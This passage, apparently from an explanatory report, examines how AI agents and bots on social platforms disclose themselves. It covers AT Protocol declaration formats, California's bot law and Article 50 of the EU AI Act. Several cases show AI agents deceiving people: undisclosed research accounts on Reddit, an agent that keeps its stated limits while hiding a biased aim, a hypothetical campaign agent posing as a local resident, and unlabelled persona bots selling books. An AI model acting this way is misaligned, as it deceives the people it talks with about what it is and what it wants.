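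This reply works well for the hobbyist, who mainly needs protection from strangers and employers. It is weaker for the activist, because a government may be able to order the platform to hand over its records, and a data breach could expose all the operators at once. The activist would have to trust the platform's security and the courts in every country that can compel it to disclose.

One way to reduce that risk would be to adapt Reddit's plans for verifying that accounts have a human behind them. Help Net Security reports that Huffman prefers outside services that would not reveal a user's real-world identity to Reddit or their Reddit username to anyone else. Such a service could also confirm that a bot has a real operator and pass on messages without telling the platform who the operator is. Users may distrust even that arrangement. PPC Land reports that several threatened to leave if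 Reddit made ID checks mandatory, whatever the technical safeguards. Reddit's assurances also concern its checks on people, and a developer who signs a commercial agreement with the company is unlikely to remain anonymous to it.

Private registration works less well on networks without a central company. On Mastodon, a bot's operator could register with the administrator of one server, who might be a volunteer with little protection against hackers or legal demands. Moderators on other servers would still see only what the account published. They could ask the administrator to pass on a complaint, but would depend on that person to answer. For these networks, a public link to the operator's pseudonymous account, confirmed by both accounts, is probably the better default. The activist would still need an exemption, or a trusted organisation willing to be named as the operator.

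## The case for a machine-readable statement of purpose and autonomy

Readers who know an account's operator know whom to complain to, but not what the account will do. A newspaper could run one agent that posts headlines and another that argues with readers about them, and both would carry the same automation label and name the same operator. Some developers and some AI agents therefore want every agent to publish a machine-readable record of what it is for, what it can do and how freely it acts.

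A machine-readable statement of purpose and autonomy would let people and software treat agents differently. A reader might hide agents that start conversations with strangers and keep those that answer when asked, and a directory could list the agents that do research. Agents could use these statements too. In February 2026 astral100 described a thread in which several AI agents had begun talking to one another, sending a rapidly growing number of notifications to dame.is, the user who had started it. A rule against answering other bots could prevent that and would need only a bot label. A rule that lets an agent answer a translation bot but ignore other debating agents would need information about what each account is for.

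### Two formats on the AT Protocol

Developers on the AT Protocol define a new kind of record by writing a lexicon, a schema that lists the record's fields and the values each may hold. Any account can then store records of that kind in its own repository. Supporting a new lexicon needn't take much work. According to Paul Frazee's *Lyrics to the blogpost about AI and atproto* (2026), AI coding agents get good results when developers just give them the lexicon.

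One such format is `studio.voyager.account.autonomy`, or voyager for short. DepScope's *autonomy lexicon* (2025), an entry in an index of software packages, dates voyager's first release to 17 November 2025. *@voyager/autonomy-lexicon*, by the developer taurean.bryant.land, links to a web form where operators can publish a record without writing code.

*AI Agent Disclosure for ATProto*, a draft that penny.hailey.at published in January 2026, proposes the other format, a record called `app.bsky.agent.disclosure`. It builds on `systems.witchcraft.disclosure`, an earlier format created by an account named Kira, which also published a live record in it. According to the draft, that record proved that the idea worked.

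AI agents helped write these proposals. Penny, an AI agent operated by hailey.pet, published the January draft, which thanks astral100, another AI agent, for helping to turn the ideas into a specification. The choice of fields can be judged on its merits, but the agents were writing rules for accounts like their own, and it isn't clear how much their operators directed the work.

The table compares the two formats.

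| What the field covers | January 2026 proposal | Voyager record |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | `isAI`: required, must be true | `usesGenerativeAI`: optional, true or false |
| Operator | `operator`: required, a handle or DID | `responsibleParty`: optional, with optional type, name, contact and DID |
| Abilities | `capabilities`: required, a list such as posting or replying | No field |
| Purpose | `purpose`: recommended, a brief description | No separate field, but `description` (optional, up to 300 characters) can include it |
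| Autonomy | `autonomyLevel`: recommended; supervised, semi-autonomous or autonomous | `automationLevel`: optional; human, assisted, collaborative or automated |
| Limits on behaviour | `limitations`: recommended, a list | No field |
| Model and other services | `model`: recommended | `externalServices`: optional, up to 20 entries |
| Link to more information | No field | `disclosureUrl`: optional |
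| Date of the declaration | `createdAt`: optional | `createdAt`: required |
| Version of the format | `version`: optional | No field |

The voyager format covers more kinds of account than the January format. The tide-table bot from earlier can't truthfully use the January format, because `isAI` must be true and the bot uses no AI model. Under voyager, its operator could set `automationLevel` to "automated" and `usesGenerativeAI` to false. A person could also publish a voyager record with the level "human", though a dishonest operator could do the same for a bot.

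The two autonomy scales also differ in that the January scale is mostly about approval, while voyager's is closer to measuring how people and software share the work. In the January format, a person approves each action of a supervised agent, a semi-autonomous agent acts alone within set boundaries while a person remains available, and an autonomous agent runs with minimal human intervention. The Zurich accounts would have counted as supervised in that format, since a researcher checked every comment before it was posted. On voyager's scale, their operators could have defended either "collaborative" or "automated", because software chose the posts and wrote the replies.

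### What each format requires

Neither format requires a statement of purpose, which is surprising because much of the case for structured records depends on it. The January draft requires the operator to be named so that people can contact somebody when an agent misbehaves. It also requires capabilities to be listed, because an agent that only reads calls for less caution than one that posts.

The January rules require a record to name someone, though a pseudonymous handle is enough. An operator who is willing to disclose automation but not to give even a handle can't produce a valid record. The rules also can't ensure that a record is useful, since an operator could list "posting" as the only capability. Requiring a field has an effect only where software checks records against the schema and rejects incomplete ones.

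Under voyager, a record containing only a date is valid, so an app can't count on any other field being there. But this lets operators disclose only as much as they are comfortable with. The activist who reposts deleted government statements, for example, could mark the account as automated and leave the responsible party blank.

A developer who makes too many fields mandatory will find the mistake hard to undo. *AI Agent Autonomy Declaration Schema*, the voyager documentation for a Bluesky agent template called Cloudseeding, lists the protocol's rules for changing a lexicon, or data schema. Developers can add optional fields later but can't remove required ones, and a change that breaks the old format needs a new name. Voyager's list of external services was added later in this way, at taurean.bryant.land's request in *add a field in the autonomy PDS record / lexicon*. If the January format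 had been widely adopted and operators had then objected to listing capabilities, its maintainers would have had to create a second format and persuade everyone to switch.

Tools can require more information than the format does. Cloudseeding's instructions require the responsible party's name and contact details, although a voyager record is valid without them. While the formats are new, tools seem a better place for strict rules, because a template's author can change a setup form at any time.

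Developers also have to agree on which fields are required. *Publishing Agent Identity*, a guide for agent developers by cpfiffer, incorrectly lists the operator's DID as a required voyager field. An app that follows the guide might reject valid records that omit it.

### A declaration for a news-summary agent

Suppose that a local newspaper, the Harbour Gazette, runs an agent called Harbour Digest. The agent posts short summaries of the paper's articles and answers questions from people who mention it. Nobody approves its posts in advance, but an editor reads them each evening and can switch it off. With invented identifiers, its declaration in the January format could look like this:

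```json
{
  "$type": "app.bsky.agent.disclosure",
  "isAI": true,
  "operator": "did:plc:harbour-gazette",
  "capabilities": ["posting", "replying"],
  "model": "Claude",
  "purpose": "Summarises Harbour Gazette articles and answers questions about them",
  "autonomyLevel": "semi-autonomous",
  "limitations": ["replies only when mentioned", "does not follow accounts"],
  "createdAt": "2026-11-02T08:00:00.000Z"
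}
```

The voyager version contains much of the same information in different places:

```json
{
  "$type": "studio.voyager.account.autonomy",
  "automationLevel": "automated",
  "usesGenerativeAI": true,
  "description": "Summarises Harbour Gazette articles and answers questions about them. Replies only when mentioned.",
  "responsibleParty": {
    "type": "organization",
    "name": "Harbour Gazette",
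    "contact": "digest@example.com",
    "did": "did:plc:harbour-gazette"
  },
  "externalServices": ["Claude API"],
  "createdAt": "2026-11-02T08:00:00.000Z"
}
```

The voyager record is more helpful to a reader with a complaint because it includes an email address. The promise to reply only when mentioned is now in the description because voyager has no field for limits. The autonomy level fits poorly, since "collaborative" would exaggerate the editor's role and "automated" understates how closely the agent is watched.

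An app that wants to read the voyager record sends this request to the server that hosts the agent's repository:

```
GET /xrpc/com.atproto.repo.getRecord
  ?repo=did:plc:harbour-digest
  &collection=studio.voyager.account.autonomy
  &rkey=self
```

`repo` identifies the account, `collection` is the kind of record, and `rkey` is the record's name within the collection. Both formats use the name `self`, so each account can have only one declaration per format and an app doesn't have to search for it. To read the January version, the app would change only the `collection` value.

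If the record exists, the server returns it. This shows that whoever controls Harbour Digest's account published the claims in it. The app could then display "AI agent, run by Harbour Gazette" on the profile, ideally after checking that the newspaper's own account confirms the link. If the record doesn't exist, the server returns an error, which shows only that the account has no declaration in that format. It may have one in the other format.

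Although these records are machine-readable, software can't easily compare all of their fields. An app can easily sort accounts by `automationLevel`, which has four expected values, or by `usesGenerativeAI`, which has two, but it can't compare purposes without interpreting the text. Capabilities are also hard to compare because neither their wording nor their level of detail is fixed. The sample record in the January draft lists "posting" and "replying", while the example in a third format, cpfiffer's `network.comind.identity`, lists "text-generation" and "code-execution". An app that searched for "posting" would miss an agent that described the same ability as "text-generation".

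cpfiffer advises operators to publish both the comind and voyager records so that more software can read at least one. That is reasonable advice for now, but operators then have to keep the two consistent. Comind's levels are autonomous, semi-autonomous, bot and scheduled, so Harbour Digest might be "semi-autonomous" in one record and "automated" in the other, and an app that read both could mistake an honest declaration for a contradictory one.

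### What outsiders can check

According to AT Protocol's home page, posts, likes, follows and profiles on the protocol are public, and anyone can subscribe to a live stream of all public activity without an API key. Outsiders can therefore compare parts of an account's declaration with what the account does.

Capabilities are the easiest part to check. If an agent listed only "posting" but its repository held hundreds of replies and 4,000 follows, the list would be wrong or out of date. But a lack of replies in the repository wouldn't show that an agent was wrong to list "replying", because it may not have replied to anyone yet.

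The capability list also repeats much of what a reader could see by scrolling through the agent's account, so it is most useful for an agent with no history. The limitations field is more informative, because past behaviour can't show whether an agent that hasn't followed anyone has a rule against it or just hasn't done it yet. The January draft recommends this field but doesn't require it, and voyager doesn't have it.

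Some limits concern activity that the public can't see. For example, the sample record in the January draft includes "cannot DM". A person who received a direct message from the agent would know that the claim was false, but nobody else could confirm that the agent had sent none.

Purpose, model and human review are much harder to verify. An operator could declare one company's model and switch to a cheaper one without changing the format of the posts. Timing gives some evidence about review. If a "supervised" agent answered every mention within two seconds, day and night, it is unlikely that a person approved each reply. Slow replies are weak evidence of review, though, because software can delay them. The Zurich software added random delays of up to three hours.

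The record's signature proves only who published the claims, so outsiders mostly have to trust the operator about what happens behind the account.

### Writing a purpose that someone can check

The sample record in the January draft gives the agent's purpose as "Trust & safety research, community engagement, AT Protocol exploration". It is hard to think of a post that would contradict this, because the operator could cite any of the three purposes, and "community engagement" alone could cover a friendly reply, an argument about politics or an advertisement.

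Even a more precise statement might not describe an agent that does several jobs. A general assistant answers whatever people ask, so its purpose in a given conversation depends partly on the user. Operators also change what they use their agents for. A newspaper might use an agent for summaries at first and later tell it to promote subscriptions as well.

A purpose statement is easier to check if it lists commitments about public behaviour. Harbour Digest's could read: "Posts up to ten summaries a day of Harbour Gazette articles, each with a link. Replies only to posts that mention it. Does not like, repost or follow." Software could count the day's posts, look for a link to the newspaper in each one, and search the repository for likes, reposts and follows. It could also check whether each reply answers a post that mentions the agent. A person would still have to judge whether the summaries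 were accurate.

Even this test needs careful wording. Someone who replies directly to a Harbour Digest post may not type its handle. Most people would expect the agent to be free to answer, but a strict check would count that answer as a violation. The person who mentioned the agent might also have deleted their post, in which case the checker should treat the evidence as missing.

Short standard phrases would make it easier to check many agents. The comind format has a `constraints` field for stating the rules an agent will follow, and cpfiffer's guide defines five common ones.

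| Constraint | What the agent promises | Whether outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|
| `mention-only-engagement` | To engage only when somebody explicitly mentions it | Mostly, by tracing its replies, likes and follows |
| `read-only` | Never to post | Yes, by looking for posts |
| `no-unsolicited-dm` | Never to send direct messages that nobody asked for | Only recipients can tell |
| `transparent-cognition` | To publish its reasoning | They can read what it publishes, but not tell whether this is complete |
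| `human-in-loop` | To have a person approve its actions | No, though timing may cast doubt on it |

A moderator could enforce `mention-only-engagement` without knowing why the agent exists. A platform could enforce the same rule on every bot, as Hachyderm more or less does, but declared constraints let different agents have different limits. An alert service might need to post fifty times during a storm, while an agent that answers questions about recipes has no reason to start a conversation.

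But operators choose their own commitments. If Curation Lab's operator had promised nothing about how often the account would post or whom it would reply to, software would have found no violation. At most, an app could treat an agent with no stated limits more cautiously than one with several.

An agent can also keep its commitments about behaviour while hiding its aim. Harbour Digest, for example, could keep all its promises while summarising only the articles that flattered the mayor. A researcher might notice the pattern by comparing the summaries with everything the newspaper published, and a moderator might question the agent about its instructions, but neither could look up a record to confirm or rule out a hidden aim.

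Frequent changes are easier to handle. Each account holds one declaration per format, so an updated record replaces the old one, and an operator could remove a promise just after breaking it. The `createdAt` date wouldn't expose this, since the operator's software writes it. The January draft suggests that services monitor the public stream and index declarations as operators create or update them. If a service also kept the old versions and recorded when it received each one, a moderator could check which promises applied when the agent made a disputed post.

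Operators could instead report what their agents have done. astral100's *The Comprehension Problem* proposes that when an agent builds a profile or summary from somebody's public posts, its operator should publish a record of whose posts the agent analysed and roughly how many. The people named could then object to something specific. But outsiders would rarely notice a missing report, because they can't see an agent analyse posts as they can see it follow an account.

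### What became of the official agent definitions

A common official format would spare developers from supporting several competing ones, and in early 2026 the AT Protocol seemed about to get one. On 7 February, astral100 reported that the protocol team was adding two lexicons, `com.atproto.unspecced.agent` and `agentAssignment`, which the user edavis.dev had spotted. The `com.atproto` prefix suggested that they were meant for the whole network, not just Bluesky. astral100 was sure that official definitions would arrive, but unsure whether they would incorporate the community's formats or compete with them.

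The word "unspecced" was a reason for caution, because AT Protocol's *Lexicon Style Guide* tells developers to put "unspecced" or "temp" in the names of endpoints that are experimental, unstable or not intended to work across different software.

The agent definitions do not seem to have become part of the protocol. In June 2026, the full list of definitions in the AT Protocol SDK, a Python toolkit generated automatically from the lexicons, contained no `com.atproto.unspecced` group and no agent record under any other name. The September version had no such group either. The toolkit did include formats from outside Bluesky, such as the declaration that the messaging company Germ Network uses, so it can include community formats.

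Bluesky's *AT Protocol Roadmap (Spring 2026)* (2026) set out plans for non-public data, account management and better developer tools, but not for agent declarations. The official atproto tutorial recommends no record beyond the bot self-label. In the October post, Frazee argues at length that the protocol suits AI agents, but doesn't propose a way for them to declare a purpose. The team most likely dropped the definitions or never took them beyond an experiment.

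The community hasn't agreed on a replacement. Lexicon Community, a volunteer group with Bluesky on its steering committee, maintains shared formats that no single company owns. As of late September 2026, its website listed formats for calendars, bookmarks and people's preferences about how AI may use their public data, but none for agents. In July, one of its working groups began developing a standard way for services, such as feeds and account hosts, to describe their roles and abilities (*Working group*, 2026). Agents could use a similar standard, and anyone can propose a working group.

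Ownership of the format's name may also have held back the January proposal. The voyager project's developer notes, *CLAUDE.md*, explain that its lexicon has to be published from the voyager.studio account because the lexicon's name is based on that domain. By the same rule, a format whose name begins with `app.bsky` would need Bluesky's cooperation to become official. The January draft addressed this by suggesting that agents start with a community name and ask Bluesky to adopt the format if enough of them used it.

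### Whether disclosure should stay optional

Operators can choose whether to publish a declaration, since there is no official format and no rule that requires one. At least one of the people and agents behind the January draft thinks it should stay voluntary. On 31 January 2026, astral100 presented the draft as part of an answer to the World Economic Forum's call for a "Know Your Agent" system. Eight days later, astral100 wrote in *Toward a Voluntary Disclosure Spec* that the draft had a critical flaw because it did not specify whom the information was meant to serve.

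The effect of disclosure depends on who reads the record. A field such as `isAI: true` lets a user decide whether to talk to the agent, but a platform can use the same field to restrict the account, which gives power to whoever controls access. astral100 calls this "same data, opposite flow" and fears that a format built for users could become a way of controlling agents.

astral100 adds that mandatory disclosure would burden the wrong accounts. Spammers would lie or open new accounts, while agents with a history and a reputation would comply and face whatever restrictions followed. The essay also cites a comparison by Bryan Guffey with the pressure on gay people to come out for the good of the cause, where a free choice turned into an obligation.

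The revised principle is that agents "MAY disclose" and systems "SHALL NOT require disclosure as a condition of participation". Platforms shouldn't demote an account for having no record, and labelling services shouldn't treat a missing record as grounds for a negative label. A new optional field, `disclosureIntent`, would record whether an agent was disclosing to inform users, to be open with the community or to comply with a regulation. astral100 describes the other fields as unchanged, but since the January draft `capabilities` has gone from required to recommended, and the purpose and autonomy level have gone from recommended to optional.

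In practice, the distinction between users and authorities is not clear enough to support the argument. A labelling service on Bluesky judges agents, but it does so for users who chose to subscribe. A volunteer moderator who removes undeclared bots from a forum is using power over those accounts, but may be doing so on behalf of members who voted for the rule.

Taken literally, the "SHALL NOT" half of the principle would prevent a community such as r/changemyview from requiring agents to disclose what they are. Its members might want that requirement because the Zurich experiment gave them no chance to decide whether to talk to the agents. The revised version also conflicts with one of the January draft's main goals, letting services apply AI-specific policies automatically.

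The case against mandatory disclosure is stronger for purpose than for automation. An operator knows whether software runs an account and can answer yes or no. Purposes are harder to describe, and if an agent could lose its account over an incomplete answer, careful operators would have a reason to write something as broad as "community engagement". A platform could require the bot label and leave the more detailed record optional. Operators who made specific promises would then be doing so to earn trust.

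astral100 concedes that the principle is only an argument, and that Bluesky could make labels compulsory whenever it liked. The essay is also open about its author's interest in the outcome. astral100 would rather live in a world where it chooses to be transparent than one where transparency is "the price of participation".

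## The case for a legal duty to disclose

Under astral100's principle, no platform could make disclosure a condition of taking part. Supporters of legislation worry instead that disclosure already depends too much on what platforms and operators choose to do. A platform can rewrite its bot rules whenever it likes. X's own pages are inconsistent about whether its label is compulsory, and Reddit changed its requirements for developers several times in 2026. Operators can replace the accounts that a platform closes. A law would apply on every platform, and a regulator could fine the operator.

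Platforms have some reason to police bots without being forced to. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), an analysis of a bill on bot disclosure, points out that advertisers want to reach real consumers. But it also cites a study in which bots built on models such as ChatGPT easily obtained accounts that the platforms neither detected nor removed. A platform may also be the operator, and a company is unlikely to punish itself for breaking its own rules. Meta ran an AI character on Facebook called Liv, which presented itself as a Black queer mother of two, and the company has announced tools that let influencers create AI versions of themselves.

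California law bans one kind of deception and exempts operators from liability if they disclose, whereas EU law requires developers of AI systems to build disclosure into them.

### California's ban on deceptive bots

California passed Senate Bill 1001 (SB 1001) in 2018, and it took effect on 1 July 2019. *I Am Robot* (2019), by the law firm Perkins Coie, called it the first regulation of its kind in the United States. The act encourages disclosure but contains no general duty to disclose.

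California's *Business and Professions Code § 17940* (2018) defines a bot as an automated online account where "all or substantially all of the actions or posts" are not the result of a person. The tide-table bot and an AI agent that runs unattended both fit this definition. An account where a person writes half the posts probably doesn't. The Zurich accounts would have been a hard case because people reviewed their posts.

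The main prohibition is in California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*. It applies to anyone who uses a bot to communicate or interact online with a person in California, but only if the user intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication. The user must also intend the deception to encourage a sale or purchase, or to influence a vote in an election.

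The second condition could leave a gap for a campaign that runs an undeclared bot making only true statements about a candidate. The bot misleads readers about who is writing, but the campaign could argue that it deceived nobody about the content of the messages. A court might reply that "I live here and I'm voting for her" is false when software writes it, but that reply wouldn't work for a bot that made no personal claims. Intent is also hard to prove, since an operator can claim to have forgotten the label.

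The third condition excludes most of the uses of AI agents that worry people. A bot can pose as a trauma counsellor, befriend lonely people or argue about immigration without breaking the act, unless its operator is trying to make a sale or influence a vote.

Someone who discloses that the account is a bot isn't liable under the section. The disclosure must be "clear, conspicuous, and reasonably designed to inform" the people the bot deals with. The act doesn't prescribe a format, so a badge on every post would probably be enough, but a line in the biography, like ComradeClaw's, is riskier. An operator who discloses can still break other laws, such as California's rules on false advertising.

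The act places no duties on platforms, which means X and Reddit don't have to look for undeclared bots, label them or remove them. It also has no express enforcement mechanism, so prosecutors must rely on broader laws such as the state's ban on unlawful business practices.

AB 410, the 2025 bill the committee analysed, would have turned this narrow ban into a general duty. Under the committee's proposed amendments, anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it disclosed at first contact that it was a bot, answered truthfully when asked, and didn't try to mislead people about being one. Prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation. The duty would have covered only bots that a reasonable person could take for human. The bill would also have deleted the sentence exempting platforms, so platforms would have had to disclose their own bots.

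California's Assembly passed AB 410, but a Senate committee held the bill on 29 August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). The legislative history in the 2026 text of the state's *Business and Professions Code § 17941* (2018) still lists only the original enactment.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the provider, the person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The operator of a social media agent is normally its deployer, someone who uses a system under their own authority. An operator who builds an agent around a bought-in language model and runs it under their own name is probably also its provider, because Article 50 regulates finished systems more than the models inside them.

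Three of the Article's duties matter for agents on social platforms.

| Paragraph | Who must act | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider | Design the system so that people know they are interacting with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| 50(2) | Provider | Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
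| 50(4) | Deployer | Label deepfakes, and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |

The later date for older systems comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission had proposed six extra months and the Parliament three, and the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes the final four months as a last-minute agreement. The omnibus did not delay providers' duty to tell people they are dealing with AI. That duty has applied to old and new systems since August, and all three duties are now in force.

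The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) leave little doubt that Article 50(1) covers social media agents. They list "AI bots on social networks and media" among the covered systems, whether the bot or the person starts the exchange. They exclude simple automated replies that don't use AI, so the tide-table bot has no duties under the article. If a provider can't tell in advance whether an agent will interact with people, the agent should disclose that it is an AI wherever such interaction is reasonably likely.

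Under the guidelines, agents must also disclose the person on whose behalf they act. This goes further than the basic duty in Article 50(1) to inform people that they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission justifies the addition by the need for accountability when somebody delegates authority to software. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Article means. Until it does, a provider who ignores this additional duty takes a legal risk without clearly breaking the law.

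According to the European Commission, metadata that people can't see is not enough by itself to satisfy Article 50(1). Bluesky's `bot` value therefore helps a provider comply only where the reader's app shows it as a visible badge. A vague word such as "assistant" isn't enough either. One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, though the agent must also disclose its nature whenever someone asks. The guidelines suggest that agents could prove their identity with credentials from the EU's digital identity wallets, similar to the signed credentials researchers have proposed.

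An operator can't avoid the duty just by keeping a person available to review the agent's messages. The exception is for messages that a person has properly reviewed and sent as the main participant in the conversation. Article 50(1) leaves a gap, however, because it binds providers. An operator who instructs a ready-made agent to hide what it is may not break that paragraph, though the provider has to design the agent so that this is difficult.

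Article 50(4) binds deployers directly, including when they post on social media. The guidelines give the example of an AI-generated storm warning on a meteorological institute's profile, which needs a label unless a person has reviewed it and somebody has taken editorial responsibility. Harbour Digest, the invented news agent from earlier, would probably need one too, because its editor reads the posts each evening, after the public has seen them. To rely on the exception, the newspaper would have to check the facts as part of its review and publish the name and contact details of whoever is responsible.

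Companies that only host other people's AI content have no duties under Article 50. The Commission strongly encourages them to preserve labels and help users detect AI content, but a platform that removed every marking could be liable only under another law.

The penalties are much heavier than those California considered. Regulators can fine a provider or deployer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. Anyone who believes somebody has broken the rules can complain to a national authority.

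The Commission also published the EU's final code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content in June 2026. The code is voluntary, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* reports. Under the amended Act, the Commission assesses such codes only against paragraphs 2 and 4 of the Article. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it marks its agent's text properly, but not that the agent tells people what it is.

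### Whether the law reaches likes and shares

An agent can influence people without writing anything. If a thousand agents like a political post, readers may conclude that a thousand people agree with it. Before the code and the guidelines existed, it was unclear whether providers would have to mark such actions. *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* (Chan, 2025), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, argued that they probably would have to.

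The argument depends on the meaning of "outputs". Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark those systems' outputs. Most AI agents generate text, so the article covers them. Elsewhere, the Act's examples of outputs include "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments". Chan reasoned that liking a post is such a decision. The Act introduces its examples with "such as", so the list isn't complete in any case. Agents also often act by producing text, such as the structured request that a program sends to a website.

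Chan proposed writing these actions into the code of practice. Companies that signed the code would attach metadata to every web request and browser action by their agents. For a web request, this could be as simple as an extra line reading `AI_generated: True`. The provider would sign the metadata so that platforms could verify it, and could also include its own identifier and a pseudonymous tag for the user. A platform that caught an agent breaking its rules could report the tag to the provider, which could stop the user without the platform learning their name.

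The proposal would make agents easier to count when their operators are honest, but it would do little to identify agents run by dishonest operators. Chan acknowledges that an operator can remove the label by deleting one line from a request, and the agent's action will still go through. A platform might also receive the metadata and never show it to users. The approach would work better if platforms refused or restricted requests without a valid label, which the Article doesn't require them to do.

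In July 2026 the Commission took the opposite view of what the Article covers. Its guidelines exclude actions that people aren't meant to perceive directly, such as web requests and browser actions. That description doesn't quite fit a like, because although nobody sees the request, its purpose is to add to a number that people do see. The guidelines would exclude likes anyway, because they also leave out very short sequences of numbers or symbols. They also exclude output that merely reproduces existing content, which would cover most reposts.

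The Commission's reading fits the Article better, since a like is hard to describe as synthetic audio, images, video or text, but it does not address the problem Chan identified. A platform could partly solve that problem without a change in the law by showing separately how many of a post's likes came from accounts with an automation label.

### A campaign agent under both laws

Suppose the campaign team of a mayoral candidate called Marsh builds an agent around a commercial language model. The agent replies to people who post about local politics and likes posts that praise Marsh. It runs unattended, and its profile describes an invented resident of the city. The following table compares how the two laws would treat the agent, first if the city were in California and then if it were in the EU.

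| What the agent does | California's SB 1001 | Article 50 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a false claim to win a vote | Unlawful, if a prosecutor can prove the intent to deceive | The agent must disclose that it is AI, its text needs machine-readable marking, and the campaign must label the text |
| Makes a true claim to win a vote | Unclear, because the campaign may not have deceived anyone about the content | The same duties |
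| Argues about politics with no sale or vote in view | Outside the law | The same duties |
| Likes a post | Probably outside the law, since a like has little content to deceive anyone about | No marking or label for the like itself |
| Reposts a false claim to win a vote | Possibly unlawful | No marking for a plain repost |

In California, the campaign could make all these acts lawful under SB 1001 by clearly disclosing that the account is a bot. In the EU, telling people they are talking to an AI would meet only one of the three duties. The campaign could leave the text unlabelled if a qualified person checked each reply before publication and someone took editorial responsibility. The marking duty would not cover very short replies, and the labelling duty would not cover replies that express no knowledge, opinion or fact.

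It is less clear whether Article 50(1), which concerns interaction, covers likes. The guidelines describe interaction as a two-way exchange that can include actions, and a person whose post the agent likes may well get a notification. Marsh's agent has to disclose itself anyway because it also replies to people. If an agent only liked posts, there would be a decent argument that it never interacts with anyone. Whether or not the duty applies, someone who saw only the total number of likes would not learn where they came from.

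SB 1001 doesn't require the Marsh campaign to give its name, but under the Commission's guidelines the agent should disclose that it acts for the campaign. Neither law requires a statement of purpose or an autonomy level, so neither would oblige an agent to publish a record like those in the January or voyager formats.

The result would change if one of Marsh's supporters ran the agent as a hobby. The AI Act exempts individuals from deployers' duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity, so the supporter wouldn't have to label the political text. The exemption doesn't cover providers, so a supporter who had built the agent might still have to make sure it disclosed that it was an AI.

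Neither law would clearly have stopped the Zurich experiment. The researchers weren't selling anything or seeking votes, so SB 1001 wouldn't have applied. Article 50 wasn't yet in force, and it might not have applied even if it had been. The AI Act excludes systems that researchers develop and put into service solely for scientific research, and the guidelines apply this exclusion to a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human. Research ethics and data protection rules would still have applied. The rule that most clearly prohibited the accounts was r/changemyview's own, which is a problem for the view that platform rules are too weak and the law should replace them.

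### Compelled labels and free speech

In the United States, the main legal objection to a general duty is that it forces people to speak. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) made this argument in a letter about AB 410, summarised in the committee's analysis. The EFF thought a rule covering all chatbots, rather than only malicious or deceptive ones, would serve no significant interest and would violate the First Amendment. Some chatbots only deliver answers that a person wrote in advance, and people also write the code of more sophisticated ones.

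The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that AI agents are different because nobody writes the rules that produce their sentences. Developers train a model on vast amounts of text, and its replies can surprise them. The committee cited a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested that technology may weaken the link between a system's output and a human's right to free speech. It conceded that a bot closely tuned to one person's message might still implicate that person's rights.

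This reply is weaker than it looks, because Barrett was writing only for herself and about software that moderates posts. More importantly, the law would compel the operator to disclose, and the operator is a person with free speech rights, even if little of what the model writes counts as the operator's own speech.

The committee's better argument was that a disclosure rule leaves a bot free to discuss anything, requires it to state one plain fact and is less restrictive than a ban. The committee quoted a federal appeals court in New York that said judges routinely uphold disclosure requirements. But it also quoted the appeals court that covers California, which sees no constitutional difference between compelled speech and compelled silence. It is therefore hard to predict whether a general duty would survive a challenge. SB 1001 should be easier to defend because it targets deception for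 money or votes, although the committee also raised significant First Amendment concerns about that bill.

Creative work raises a separate problem. A novelist might create an agent that chats with readers as one of her characters. AB 410 would have exempted it if no reasonable person could have mistaken it for a human. The EU's exception for obvious cases is narrower, since the Commission would limit it to situations that leave "almost no doubt". The novelist could put a notice on the profile and let the character speak freely, but the agent would have to break character when a reader asked whether it was an AI. This would do little harm to most fiction, but it would ruin a work that depends on the audience being unable to tell, though people who hadn't agreed to take part in such a work might reasonably object to it.

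Oakland Privacy, a group that opposed AB 410, was more concerned about anonymity and expected that whistleblowers would eventually use bots. Its example was a bot that posted whenever a San Francisco Bay Area council put surveillance technology on its agenda. That account was openly a bot, so the example shows that a label needn't stop a bot from doing useful political work. The Commission expects agents to disclose whom they act for, which is a much greater burden than a label saying only that an account is a bot. The activist whose bot reposts deleted government statements would not have to make this disclosure while the bot used no AI, but might have to after adding a language model to answer readers' questions.

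Even if a law requires only a yes-or-no label, enforcing it could unmask anonymous speakers, as the legal scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo warned in *Regulating Bot Speech*. To fine an operator, the authorities have to find out who it is. They will sometimes suspect an account that a person runs by hand, and that person may have to give up their anonymity to prove that they aren't a bot.

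## The case for detecting automation and verifying people instead

Labels, public records and disclosure laws all rely on operators to admit that they run a bot, and the operators with the most to hide have the least reason to admit it. Some people therefore want platforms to put most of their effort into detecting automation from how accounts behave and into human verification, which means requiring proof that a person is behind a suspicious account.

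### "The Disclosure Paradox"

The AI agent astral100 argued against relying on declarations in *The Disclosure Paradox* (2026), which it published on the same day in February as its argument that disclosure should stay voluntary. The essay contends that declarations mostly identify the agents moderators have least cause to worry about. Operators who care about transparency label their agents and name themselves in the biography, while people who run influence campaigns or spam rings avoid labels because they want their accounts to pass as human.

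A case that astral100 described in May 2026 shows why an operator might leave bots unlabelled. A Bluesky user had found a cluster of unlabelled accounts that posed as ordinary people, including a nurse and a co-parenting father, and chatted with one another about hiking and night shifts. One of the accounts sold AI-generated books on Amazon. astral100 concluded that the whole community existed to sell the books, in which case bot labels would have ruined the marketing.

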